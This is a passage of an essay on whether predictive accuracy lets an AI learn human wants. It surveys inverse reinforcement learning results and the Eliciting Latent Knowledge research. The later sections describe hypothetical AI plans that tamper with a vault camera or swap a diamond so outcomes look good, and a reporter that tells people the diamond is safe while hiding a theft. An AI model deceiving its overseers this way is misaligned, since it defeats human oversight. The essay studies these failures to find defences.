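Using this measure and allowing every possible reward function, they find almost no guarantees. For example, a learner has to assume a *discount factor*, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. They prove that if this number is even slightly wrong, the worst-case error in the inferred reward function is at least 0.5, which is very large.

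Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98, but the person's real one is 0.97. A reward function could include a bonus of a million for entering some situation and a penalty for leaving it, sized so that the two cancel at 0.98. The learner would make the same predictions with or without them, so the data can't rule them out. At 0.97 they no longer cancel, and the remaining reward of about 10,000 could outweigh everything the person really wants.

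Hong and colleagues get a reassuring result about discount factors because they consider a limited family of reward functions in which only one fits best. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the family might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward function stays in it. They also show that not every mistake is harmful, because getting β wrong in the Boltzmann rule doesn't affect the inferred ranking. The failures they describe can happen but don't have to, so a learner that prefers simple reward functions might never add the million-point payments. Still, a more accurate human model is enough only if designers already know a good deal about what form people's wants take.

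### Learning from people's mistakes

Besides avoiding errors, a better human model could help an AI learn more about what people want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a learner that understands a person's biases can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. For example, if someone always picks the better of two options, her choices don't show how much better she thinks it is. If she instead follows the Boltzmann rule, she picks the better option more often the more she prefers it, so a learner that knows this can estimate the strength of her preference from her choices.

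They tested the idea on 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions, and 64 candidate reward functions. They simulated people with different biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, and gave the learner the correct model of each. The learner had 30 steps of behaviour to learn from. For every bias they tried except an uneven response to gains and losses, it did better at some strength of the bias than it did with a rational person.

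They also simulated a driver merging into a lane between two other cars. The learner was given the number of steps ahead that the driver planned, and had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed.

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss on the driver's real weight | Information gained, out of a possible 1.39 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
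| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever weight they put on speed, so their behaviour gave the learner almost no information about that weight. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake the car in front, which revealed their preference.

In the same experiments, Chan and colleagues gave the learner a wrong model, having it assume the Boltzmann rule for people with other biases. It did much worse, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting guess. On a grid with two rewards, for instance, a short-sighted person heads for the nearer one because she doesn't look far enough ahead to take the other into account. The learner concludes that the nearer reward is worth nearly as much as the other, or more.

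The learner often did much better than this when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness helped. This supports the idea that rough improvements to a human model are useful. But all these people were simulated, and the experimenters chose the bias. Someone modelling a real person has to find out which biases that person has, and Chan and colleagues point out that people have many, some of them still undiscovered.

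### Options the person never considered

A human model also needs to include which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its bright packaging catches her eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

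They simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids containing lava, and gave the robot a wrong list of the routes each person could have chosen. They measured *regret*, which here means how much true reward the robot lost by learning from the wrong list instead of the right one. They sorted the wrong lists into five types and ran 24 cases of each. The median regret was zero for every type, so a wrong list usually did no harm.

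For one type, though, the average regret was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7, while no case in the two most similar types was worse than 1.7. These robots wrongly believed that the person could have taken the best route, and didn't know about some of the routes she could have taken. The person's choice can then be the worst route on the robot's list. For example, someone with only two bad routes available takes the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, so the robot infers that she likes long walks and lava.

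Freedman and colleagues also prove that the average regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is as likely to occur one way round as the other. They suggest giving the robot a list that is too long rather than too short, which makes the worst type of mistake less likely. That would not have helped in the peanut example, because the robot's list was already too long.

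Someone who thinks accuracy is enough would see these as just more errors to fix, and would say that a robot that modelled the shopper's attention would get the peanuts right. But the losses are very uneven. An average over many cases, like the one in Hong and colleagues' bound, can look good even when a few cases go very badly.

### Human values as a natural concept

All these studies assume that the human model has a part that represents what humans want. *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth's essay on how AI might turn out well without special effort, gives a reason to think that a good predictor will develop such a part by itself.

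Wentworth concedes that a model could predict a person perfectly without anyone being able to point to the person's values in it. A simulation of every molecule in the person's body would contain those values somewhere, but nobody could locate them. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest need not have any part that stands for a tree. Yet neural networks that learn from unlabelled pictures often do have a simple internal feature for trees, sometimes a single unit.

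He explains this with what he calls *natural abstractions*. Most details of a tree, such as the exact positions of its molecules, have no effect that anyone could detect from far away, because noise drowns them out. The concept "tree" summarises the information that still matters at a distance. A predictor with limited computing power can't track every molecule, so it needs such summaries, and different predictors should settle on similar ones. Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that values are part of the information it contains, much as a branching pattern is part of what we know about a kind of tree. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict will end up with a simple internal representation of human values. (Replying to a comment, he says he is fairly confident only that the things people care about, such as trees and other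 people, are natural abstractions, and much less confident about values themselves.)

Designers would still have to get the AI to act on this representation. Wentworth imagines training it further on feedback about what people want. The feedback is only a proxy, but the AI already has a concept of human values that predicts the feedback fairly well. Using that concept might be easier for the AI than working out exactly how people produce the feedback. If so, the AI would end up pursuing human values even though the feedback was flawed.

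He gives this step a 10–20% chance of working if the representation exists. That gives the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term, when AIs that turned out well would also have to design their successors well.

Wentworth expects several things to go wrong. The feedback must be good enough to lead the AI to human values, but noisy enough that it can't learn the quirks of how people give feedback, and he says there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. Most objectives people use in training are so far from human values that even a little data would separate the two. If developers try many versions and keep the ones that seem to behave well, they may select an AI that is good at looking right. One commenter adds that a good predictor will also have concepts for what various groups of people *say* about values, and that these would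 fit feedback based on people's statements better than the values would. Wentworth agrees, and says this is why he expects the path to fail even if natural abstractions exist.

More data is therefore not always a remedy. It first helps the AI form the concept of human values. But with enough feedback data, the AI can also learn how the feedback differs from those values, as Steiner's learner could learn that people label some plastic strawberries as real. From then on, predicting the feedback better takes the AI further from what people want. Anyone who relies on Wentworth's argument therefore has to hope that training stops in time, or that the feedback contains no errors regular enough to learn.

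### Situations unlike the data

Hong and colleagues average the human model's error over the situations people were in when they acted. An agent that acts on the inferred wants will bring about other situations. Hong and colleagues say they can't guarantee how well the agent would do in an unknown environment, because in some environments a small error in the inferred wants causes a large loss.

A model's accuracy would carry over to unfamiliar plans in one case. Suppose the value of any plan is a weighted sum of known features, such as hours of comfort and money saved, and the learner has the right features but slightly wrong weights. Its error on a plan is then at most the error in the weights times the size of the plan's features, and the agent loses at most twice the largest such error by choosing the wrong plan. If the error in the weights is 0.01 and no plan has features larger than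 10, the agent loses at most 0.2, however strange the plan. If it can find plans with features as large as a million, the limit rises to 20,000.

So people who think an accurate model is enough must assume that the learner has the right form for what people want, and that its remaining errors are small compared with what the agent can do. In the heating example, the first assumption fails because comfort doesn't keep rising with temperature, and more data from the same homes wouldn't show this. Designers could ask people about hotter rooms, but they would have to think to do so before the agent turned up the boiler.

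In Wentworth's argument, the AI would learn the form of people's wants, so designers wouldn't have to write it down. But the AI's concept of human values would have to keep matching people's own in situations new to both, including those where what people value differs from what they approve of. Wentworth says nobody could tell for sure whether the approach had worked.

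## The case that the best predictor need not contain human wants

Critics of the idea that accuracy is enough make a weaker claim and a much stronger one. The weaker claim, underdetermination, is that models that attribute very different wants to people can predict their behaviour equally well, so we can't use data to choose between them. The stronger claim is that some non-intentional model, which has no part that stands for beliefs or desires, predicts people strictly better than the intended model, so choosing a model by its accuracy would favour the non-intentional one.

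Designers can set the learner's starting odds to favour the intended model, but enough data will overturn those odds if a rival model predicts even slightly better. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 for the intended model. If the rival predicts equally well, they stay at 1,000 to 1 however much data comes in. If the rival's log loss is lower by 0.01 per choice, the odds are even after about 700 choices and about half a million to one in the rival's favour after 2,000.

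### One policy, many sets of wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a version of the weaker claim. To make the learner's job as easy as possible, they assume it already knows how the world works and what the person would do in every situation. This complete description of her behaviour is her *policy*, π. A learner that has π can predict her perfectly and gains nothing from watching her further.

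The learner still has to split the policy into two parts. The reward function R gives each action's value to her in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all her reasoning, including her biases. A pair fits her if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner applied to the reward function produces exactly what she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. They prove this by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

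For example, suppose someone buys a lottery ticket when the jackpot is large and keeps her money when it is small. All five of these pairs fit her behaviour:

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What an AI maximising this reward would aim for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended | Picks what looks best, but exaggerates the odds of winning | More money is better | Her having more money |
| Indifferent | Does what she does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Nothing in particular |
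| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | Her carrying on exactly as now |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | Her doing anything else |
| Reversed | The intended planner, but aiming for the opposite of its reward | Less money is better | Her having less money |

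Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The reversed pair fits the same behaviour because its two minus signs cancel. Someone who wanted to be poor, but always aimed for the opposite of what she wanted, would behave just like someone who wanted money and pursued it.

An AI that can't rule out any reward function has no safe way to act. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another is worth −1, but the AI doesn't know which is which. If it always picks the same option, it could lose 2. Tossing a coin limits its average loss to 1, and no other strategy can guarantee a smaller loss.

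Opposite wants can also lead to the same action without a strange planner. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house. Her opponent can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She might want his money and think, from the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her wants in this hand are exact opposites in the two cases, but they lead to the same call because her beliefs also differ. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) deals with this uncertainty about beliefs. An agent's behaviour can be consistent with several models of the world, which leaves open a range of actions it might take when circumstances change.

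We could probably find out what Alice wants by watching her play other hands. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but say that doing so already requires many assumptions about how people think. They also suggest looking inside Alice's reasoning to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from her opponent's manner. That would work if we knew which parts of her brain represented the cards and which the opponent, but finding that out is itself a hard problem.

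Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in inferring rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change behaviour, but this ambiguity is harmless because the options stay in the same order. An observer who has watched a rational person in only a few environments may be unsure what she wants, but watching her in more can resolve the uncertainty. More environments don't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because the policy already covers every situation.

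In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this with a theory that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could change the relative odds of the two theories, but this doesn't matter in physics because they give the same predictions. An AI, however, would act differently depending on which set of wants it maximised. A commenter gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. Perhaps she would prefer not to need coffee and drinks it out of weakness, or perhaps she "really" wants heroin, as her behaviour would suggest if she tried it, and her mistake is not trying it. Each view can fit everything she does if paired with a suitable account of her irrationality.

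### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

No pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy itself, because adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns the pair into the policy. The degenerate pairs are only a few lines longer than the policy, so they are close to the shortest length possible. The greedy pair, for example, consists of the program for the policy, a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the program outputs, and a loop that picks the action with the highest reward. The reversed pair is about as long as the intended one, because it only adds two minus signs.

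These results depend on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the intended pair has a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to languages that can briefly express steps like "pick the highest".

The proof allows the intended pair to be slightly shorter than the degenerate ones, and a slight difference could be decisive. Under the usual version of the rule, each extra bit of program halves a pair's starting probability, so an advantage of 100 bits would make the intended pair about 10³⁰ times as likely. The reversed pair would still have substantial probability, because the minus signs might add only a few bits. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is longer, but most of their case is qualitative.

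They argue that the intended pair has to contain information that the policy lacks about how far each action is a mistake. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's wants would have to include the size of this bias for each person and product. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and participants in a study of risky choices sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If judgements of rationality depend on culture and on which arguments people have heard, a program has to record which judgements it uses, and that makes it longer.

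Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have been trying to define rationality for thousands of years, and nobody has found a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour. They admit this isn't proof.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs they could not have learned from behaviour alone, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*.

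Dennett's account of the intentional stance contains such assumptions. He tells us to attribute the desires a being ought to have, beginning with survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and to require a special story before attributing harmful ones. These rules count heavily against the reversed pair. Dennett also considers a lectern that supposedly wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world. This desire correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose the desire to match. The greedy pair has the same fault, because its reward function is a copy of the policy.

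Dennett accepts that two very different interpretations of a being could in principle be equally good, but he thinks this possibility is "practically negligible" for beings as complex as humans. Even if he is right, people reach their interpretations by following his rules, which a learner that only maximises predictive accuracy doesn't have.

Mathematical results that do recover people's wants also rely on assumptions. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers can determine a reward function exactly if, for example, they know some way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. Suppose we know that keeping the money is worth exactly zero to a ticket buyer, and that she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If she buys in 70% of weeks, a ticket must be worth 0.85 to her. But if a bias towards tickets also makes her buy more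 often, 0.85 is too high.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. They assume either that she has "no regret", meaning roughly that her average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, or that she comes to follow the Boltzmann rule over time. In each setting, they prove either that certain methods of inferring her wants come with guarantees or that such guarantees are impossible. Both assumptions concern her planner, so they provide the kind of help that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs to infer human wants.

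More varied data can expose some wrong assumptions. Steinhardt and Evans return to the person who does boring tasks for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys the tasks will wrongly predict that she keeps doing them even when a shortcut to the goal appears.

Steinhardt and Evans's example of a long-term smoker is harder. He would keep smoking even if a treatment that worked for everyone were available, perhaps because he denies the health risks or is sure he would relapse. A model in which he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not find his true values even with unlimited data from random situations of this kind. People who doubt that he values smoking rely on what they know about addiction, which is hard to turn into a formal assumption.

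The weaker claim is therefore well supported, but it doesn't rule out that accuracy plus some assumptions will be enough. Designers can build in assumptions about how people choose, and Hong and colleagues showed that slightly wrong ones sometimes do little harm. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards will be enough for data to settle the remaining questions. This can work only if the data doesn't undermine those assumptions.

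### Steiner's argument that data favours other models

Steiner used to expect that an AI with the right kind of human model would learn human values automatically if designers trained it for predictive accuracy. In another essay from 2019, he says he has come to lean towards thinking that no such model exists. His argument can be set out like this:

1. A model on which people are perfectly rational can't learn human values, because it has to treat their mistakes as things they want.
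2. The learner therefore needs a family of models flexible enough to describe people's mistakes.
3. Any family flexible enough to learn human values also contains models that predict people without describing them in terms of beliefs and desires, as people describe each other.
4. At least one of these other models predicts people better than the intended model does.
5. A learner that selects only for predictive accuracy keeps the model that predicts best.
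6. So the learner keeps a model in which nothing stands for what people want, or in which the part labelled "wants" does some other job.

Steiner's key premise is the third, and it seems right for large neural networks. A network that can learn that someone exaggerates her odds of winning can also learn that she buys a lottery ticket whenever she passes a kiosk on payday. It could use that rule without representing money as something she wants. But the third premise says only that such models are available, so without the fourth the argument would end in another tie.

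Steiner's example of a simple thermostat in *Humans aren't agents* gives a reason to believe the fourth premise. We can predict the thermostat quite well by saying that it wants the house to be at a set temperature. But if someone blocks the vents to the upstairs rooms, the thermostat does nothing, so we revise the description and say that it only cares about downstairs. Each new environment requires another revision. Eventually we say that the thermostat "wants" to send a signal whenever one voltage is lower than another, and we might as well just describe the circuit.

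The argument is that as the range of environments grows, the models that best predict human behaviour refer less to wants. In the environment where humans evolved, a person would have behaved like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. Given the chance, the same person eats Doritos, so a better model is that he wants food that tastes good. If someone pumped heroin into him, he would act as if he wanted more of it, and predicting that requires anatomy and chemistry.

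These examples make the trend plausible but don't show that it holds for most human behaviour. A person in a cold bedroom might unblock the vents, then try a heater, then add a blanket, whereas a thermostat never unblocks a vent. Someone who knew only that she wanted to be warm could predict that she would keep trying. A list of her past reactions might not cover a room she had never slept in. Here, a wider range of environments can favour a model that includes her wants.

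### When people pick the examples

The fourth premise is easier to defend when the AI learns from labelled examples. As with the plastic strawberries, the true explanation of the examples is that humans picked them. Steiner adds that designers who want the AI to learn the concept behind the examples are in a sense hoping that it isn't smart enough to find this explanation. Besides mistaking lookalikes for the real thing, people might wrongly label something as good because it was unusually persuasive, like an advertisement, or even because a series of flashing lights made them press the button.

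Data can strongly favour the true explanation. Suppose people label 1,000 objects, 20 of which are plastic strawberries that everyone mistakes for real ones. A model of real strawberries that allows for a 2% error rate, but doesn't predict which labels are wrong, has an average log loss of about 0.098. A model that predicts exactly which objects fool people has a loss of zero. Over 1,000 labels, the difference multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by more than 10⁴².

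This supports only part of Steiner's argument. The better model could be a list of shapes and colours that lead people to say "strawberry", but it could also describe people who want to label real strawberries and sometimes fail to notice that one is plastic. The second model contains what people want, and it leads to a field of plastic strawberries only if the AI maximises the labels it predicts people will give instead of the want that helps explain those labels. So a model that predicts mistakes better isn't always less intentional.

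### How much prediction depends on wants

Log loss gives another reason to doubt that wants will dominate a good human model. On written records of people, it mostly measures how well a model predicts exact words. Dennett says the intentional stance can't predict a politician's exact words in a speech, though it may predict with confidence that she will side with the unions against her party.

Suppose three models predict what a politician will say in a speech for or against a strike, with invented numbers for their accuracy. The first predicts her side correctly 95% of the time but treats 1,000 possible wordings for each side as equally likely. Its log loss is 7.1. The second predicts her side no better than chance, but uses her habits of speech to narrow the wordings to 50 for each side. Its log loss is 4.6, much better than the first model's, even though it can't predict her side, the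 one thing that reveals what she wants. The third predicts her side as well as the first model and her wording as well as the second, and its log loss is 4.1.

A learner that works well will therefore predict which side she takes, because doing so improves its score. Dennett argues more generally that the intentional stance picks out real patterns. In his example, a stockbroker could order 500 shares with any of countless finger movements and tones of voice, and the market would react in the same way. Martians who predicted the exact movements but didn't see that others would have had the same effect would miss this pattern.

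An accurate model of people has to reproduce these patterns, but it might do so without using beliefs and desires. For the politician, it might represent a wish to please the unions, or combine her past votes, her donors and last week's polls into a number. If both methods predict equally well, log loss doesn't distinguish between them.

### Are beliefs and desires the cheapest way to predict people?

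One reply to Steiner is that a real AI has limited computing power, and predicting people from their beliefs and desires takes the least computation. Dennett imagines a contest between a person and a Martian who predicts everything from physics. They watch a woman answer the phone, ask whether the caller is bringing the boss to dinner, and tell him to pick up some wine. The person predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people in it, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to work out every event on the journey, including the braking that prevents a crash at a junction five miles away.

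This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI would predict people by simulating their atoms, but an AI could use other kinds of model. In the comments on *Humans aren't agents*, Steiner imagines a model with many psychological parts that conflict with or reinforce each other depending on the context. Together, these parts account for the behaviour we ordinarily explain by a person's wants, and the model could even predict what people say about their wants, but no single part represents wanting. If such a model worked well, it would need much less computing than a simulation of atoms.

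A commenter answers that someone might be able to model herself in this way, but couldn't predict what people cleverer than her would achieve. A weak chess player can't predict Garry Kasparov's moves, but can be confident that he will beat a random opponent, because he wants to win and is very good at chess. The commenter argues that the intentional stance often lets us use far less computation to predict where someone will end up than that person uses to get there. The commenter had already conceded, though, that people's need for the intentional stance doesn't mean an AI would need it.

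AI researchers have debated how a predictor would handle a person who is solving a problem. It could infer her goal and use its own planning to work out how she will pursue it. Or it could learn an approximate model of her thinking from data, just as a program can learn to predict the weather without built-in knowledge of weather. The second method might be enough for a decision that takes her a minute. If she spends two weeks on a research problem, the predictor would have to decide which lines of thought were worth following, and so would be planning about as well as she does, though not necessarily by the same steps.

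That would bring goals into the predictor without making it safe. It might be excellent at planning but only fair at working out which goal she has. Its predictions could look right throughout training, then occasionally describe a competent plan for something she doesn't want. A very accurate predictor would not make this mistake, so the danger comes from predictors that are good but less accurate than that. An optimist could answer that if a closely related model gets her goal right, training will favour it once the data include cases where the two models' predictions differ. Designers would need those cases to turn up before they relied on the predictor for important plans.

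Armstrong and Mindermann considered penalising slow programs, but this doesn't rule out their degenerate pairs either. The greedy pair looks slow because it runs the whole policy once for each possible action, but they show that a short extra piece of code removes nearly all the delay. The indifferent pair is already fast because its planner never uses the reward function and just runs the policy.

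But this result concerns only the part of the model labelled "reward". If the quickest way to compute what someone will do is to work out what she wants and plan how to get it, the indifferent planner will do that internally. Her wants would then be somewhere in the model, even though the reward function was zero everywhere. An AI that predicts people efficiently could therefore have a good internal representation of human wants, but its designers would still have to find it.

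In *The artificial intentional stance*, Steiner agrees that people may use beliefs and desires because they are efficient, but says this is "not a unique solution". His evidence is that people's own psychological models have changed over history. This shows that the details of an efficient model can vary, but it is weaker evidence that an efficient predictor could do without beliefs and desires altogether. The models he has in mind were all used by people, and an AI with a different kind of mind might find other methods more efficient.

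A designer also has to choose the computing limit. A learner with very little computing power might form only crude stereotypes, while one with a great deal can keep adding detail that improves its predictions until it no longer describes people in terms of beliefs and desires at all. Steiner wants a model between these extremes, but he doubts that training for predictive power under constraints would produce one, because the AI might settle on an efficient model of humans that no human would recognise. The designer could try several limits and keep the model whose account of people sounded right, but would then be relying on human judgement as well as efficiency to choose the model.

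## Choosing human models by criteria fixed in advance

Designers who don't trust predictive accuracy to pick out the intended model can add a second term to the score. Before training starts, they choose a property that they expect bad human models to have, such as being very long or slow to run, and penalise any model that has it:

total score = data fit + λ × penalty

Data fit here is the log loss summed over every choice in the record. The penalty measures how much of the unwanted property a model has, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The learner keeps the model with the lowest sum of log loss and weighted penalty.

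Researchers have proposed penalising human models for complexity, computing time, treating people as bad at pursuing goals, and responding to features that shouldn't matter. Even a well-chosen penalty can fail if enough data favours the model it penalises.

### When the data outweigh the penalty

Suppose a bad model has a penalty of 1 and the intended model has a penalty of 0, but the bad model's log loss is lower by δ on each choice. After n choices, the bad model's total log loss is lower by nδ and its weighted penalty is higher by λ, so it has the lower overall total once n exceeds λ/δ.

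In the example with models P, Q, R and I, P's log loss was 0.05 per choice lower than the intended model's. A penalty with λ = 50 prevents P from being selected for the first 1,000 choices, but after that P is selected. To prevent this for a million choices, λ would have to be 50,000.

A one-off penalty like this has the same effect as unfavourable starting odds. The usual preference for short programs penalises a model by about 0.69 for each extra bit. A bad model 100 bits longer than the intended one therefore starts 69 behind and, with the same δ, catches up after about 1,400 choices.

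Designers can instead make the penalty grow with the data by adding λ to the *average* log loss. Each choice then adds λ to the bad model's penalty and δ to its advantage in fit, so the number of choices no longer affects whether it wins. A λ of 0.06 keeps P out however long the record is, but 0.04 never does.

The drawback of a growing penalty is that data might never overcome it if the intended model turns out to have the property that the designers penalised, whereas a long record could overcome a one-off penalty. The designers also can't work out how large λ needs to be, because that depends on how much better the bad model predicts than the intended one, and they don't know which model is the intended one.

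If δ is zero, the two models fit equally well, so even a tiny penalty is enough to settle the choice, as long as it falls on the model we want to reject.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

The Alignment Research Center, a research group founded by Paul Christiano, has produced the fullest record of attempts to find such a penalty. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor predicts what the vault's camera would show for any given sequence of actions. The AI searches many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. It might find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. People would see nothing wrong in the video, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it without representing the swap or the tampering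 somewhere.

Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People supply the training answers for cases simple enough that they can be confident about what happened.

They want training to produce a *direct translator*, which translates the predictor's results into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault. But training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. When a plan fools people, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator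 answers that the diamond is safe.

Asking about a diamond is much easier than asking what people want, but the selection problem is the same. The human simulator is a human model that predicts what people would say, and an AI that relied on it would go back to choosing plans that only look good. Christiano and colleagues also think that truthful answers to plain questions might be enough for safety. An AI that reliably kept people safe could let them settle the harder questions about values later.

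If people ever mislabel a case, as with the plastic strawberries, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake. If they mislabel one case in 1,000, its advantage is about 0.008 per answer, so a one-off penalty of 50 would outweigh that advantage for only about 6,300 answers.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside. They think there are plausible ways to remove all the errors from the training data, but that getting the direct translator would still be hard. Without errors, the two reporters fit the data equally well, so the remaining task is to find a way to penalise the human simulator.

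They look for one by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which that method produces the wrong reporter. A single plausible situation is enough to defeat the method, even if it is unlikely, because they want a method that would keep working however capable AIs become. Their counterexamples therefore show that a penalty could fail, but give little idea of how often it would.

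### Three penalties and what defeats them

The builder suggests penalising complexity, because a direct translator sounds simpler than a human simulator. The translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world.

The breaker responds by proposing a very large predictor. The human simulator doesn't get longer as the predictor grows, because its length depends only on how people understand the world. The direct translator may get longer, because a predictor that works with atoms or fields is further from human concepts than one that works with solid objects. Past some point, the penalty applies mainly to the direct translator, and this can happen even if the reporter answers only one kind of question. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem showed that simplicity may fail to separate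 good and bad accounts of a person, and here it could favour the bad one.

The builder next proposes penalising computing time. To answer even one question, a human simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion as a person would. The predictor has already done its reasoning, so a direct translator might just look up the result.

But if the predictor has ten trillion internal variables, looking up the result could mean combining a huge number of them. People's reasoning about the training videos may be fairly easy, so the human simulator could do it with a fixed amount of computation. Harder cases might not help. If someone in a video wrote a message in an unbreakable code, for example, the direct translator couldn't read it either. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample the least discouraging so far, because they couldn't rule out a set of training questions on which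 the direct translator would be clearly faster.

A third penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor produces the predicted video last, and a human simulator needs that video to answer. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond. So the builder penalises each reporter for its own computation plus all the computation the predictor must do before the reporter can answer.

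The breaker imagines a robber who first tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and who will steal the diamond only if the tampering succeeds. Once he controls the camera, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet clear whether he will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. This reporter avoids the penalty because it no longer waits for the video, but it still hides the theft.

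Another of their attempts gives an even clearer example of a nearest unblocked model. A direct translator works only with the predictor it was trained on, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. The builder therefore penalises reporters that work with many predictors. The breaker responds by adding a short check to the human simulator that makes it output nonsense unless the predictor is the expected one. The simulator then works with only one predictor but is otherwise unchanged. The check can still make it longer, since it has to store enough information to recognise the predictor, but only slightly if the predictor has a short description.

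Some penalty may still work. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists, even for the worst case. He and his colleagues thought that several of their ideas made it harder for the human simulator to succeed, and that combining them might work better than any one alone.

### Looking for goals inside a predictor

Designers could also favour models that represent people as competent at pursuing their goals. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal for an AI that serves one person (the operator), describes a way to do this. The learner first chooses its predictor for accuracy alone. The designers' criterion applies only afterwards, in the search for the operator's goals inside that predictor, so more data can't outweigh it the way it could outweigh a one-off penalty added to the accuracy score.

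The designers first train a *world model*, which predicts future observations from past ones. A program then searches the world model for whatever represents the operator, and assigns a probability to each policy she might be following. Another program turns these into probabilities for her possible goals. Once the results are good enough, the designers add a search for the actions whose predicted outcomes best meet those goals. The estimate of her goals should improve as the world model improves.

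To score a candidate goal, the AI compares the operator's policy with policies drawn at random. It finds the probability that a random policy would achieve more of that goal than hers does. If this probability is tiny, she would have to be very good at pursuing the goal, which counts in its favour. In bits,

competence = −log₂(probability that a random policy does better)

The AI also prefers goals that a short program can express. In the simplest version, one extra bit of competence makes up for one extra bit of program length.

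Suppose only one random policy in 1,000 would make the ticket buyer richer than her own policy does. The goal "more money" then has a competence of about 10 bits. A more elaborate goal, "more money, but lottery tickets on paydays", might fit her behaviour so well that only one random policy in a million would do better, for a competence of about 20 bits. If the exception adds 30 bits to the length of the goal, "more money" wins by 20 bits, or about a million to one, and the AI treats the tickets as a mistake. If it adds only 5 bits, the elaborate goal wins by 32 to one, and the AI concludes that she wants tickets. The result depends on how heavily competence is weighed against length, and the three researchers expect to have to set that weighting by testing the method on simpler agents.

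One commenter objected that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that this kind of inference is impossible without assumptions beyond simplicity. One of the researchers replied that the preference for competence is such an assumption. This preference deals with the reversed account of the ticket buyer, on which she wants to be poor. Nearly any random policy would make her poorer than her own does, so she would have almost no competence at that goal. But the greedy reward function rewards her for doing exactly what she does. No policy can beat hers at that, so her competence is the highest possible, and only the function's length counts against it.

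The researchers list many other problems themselves:

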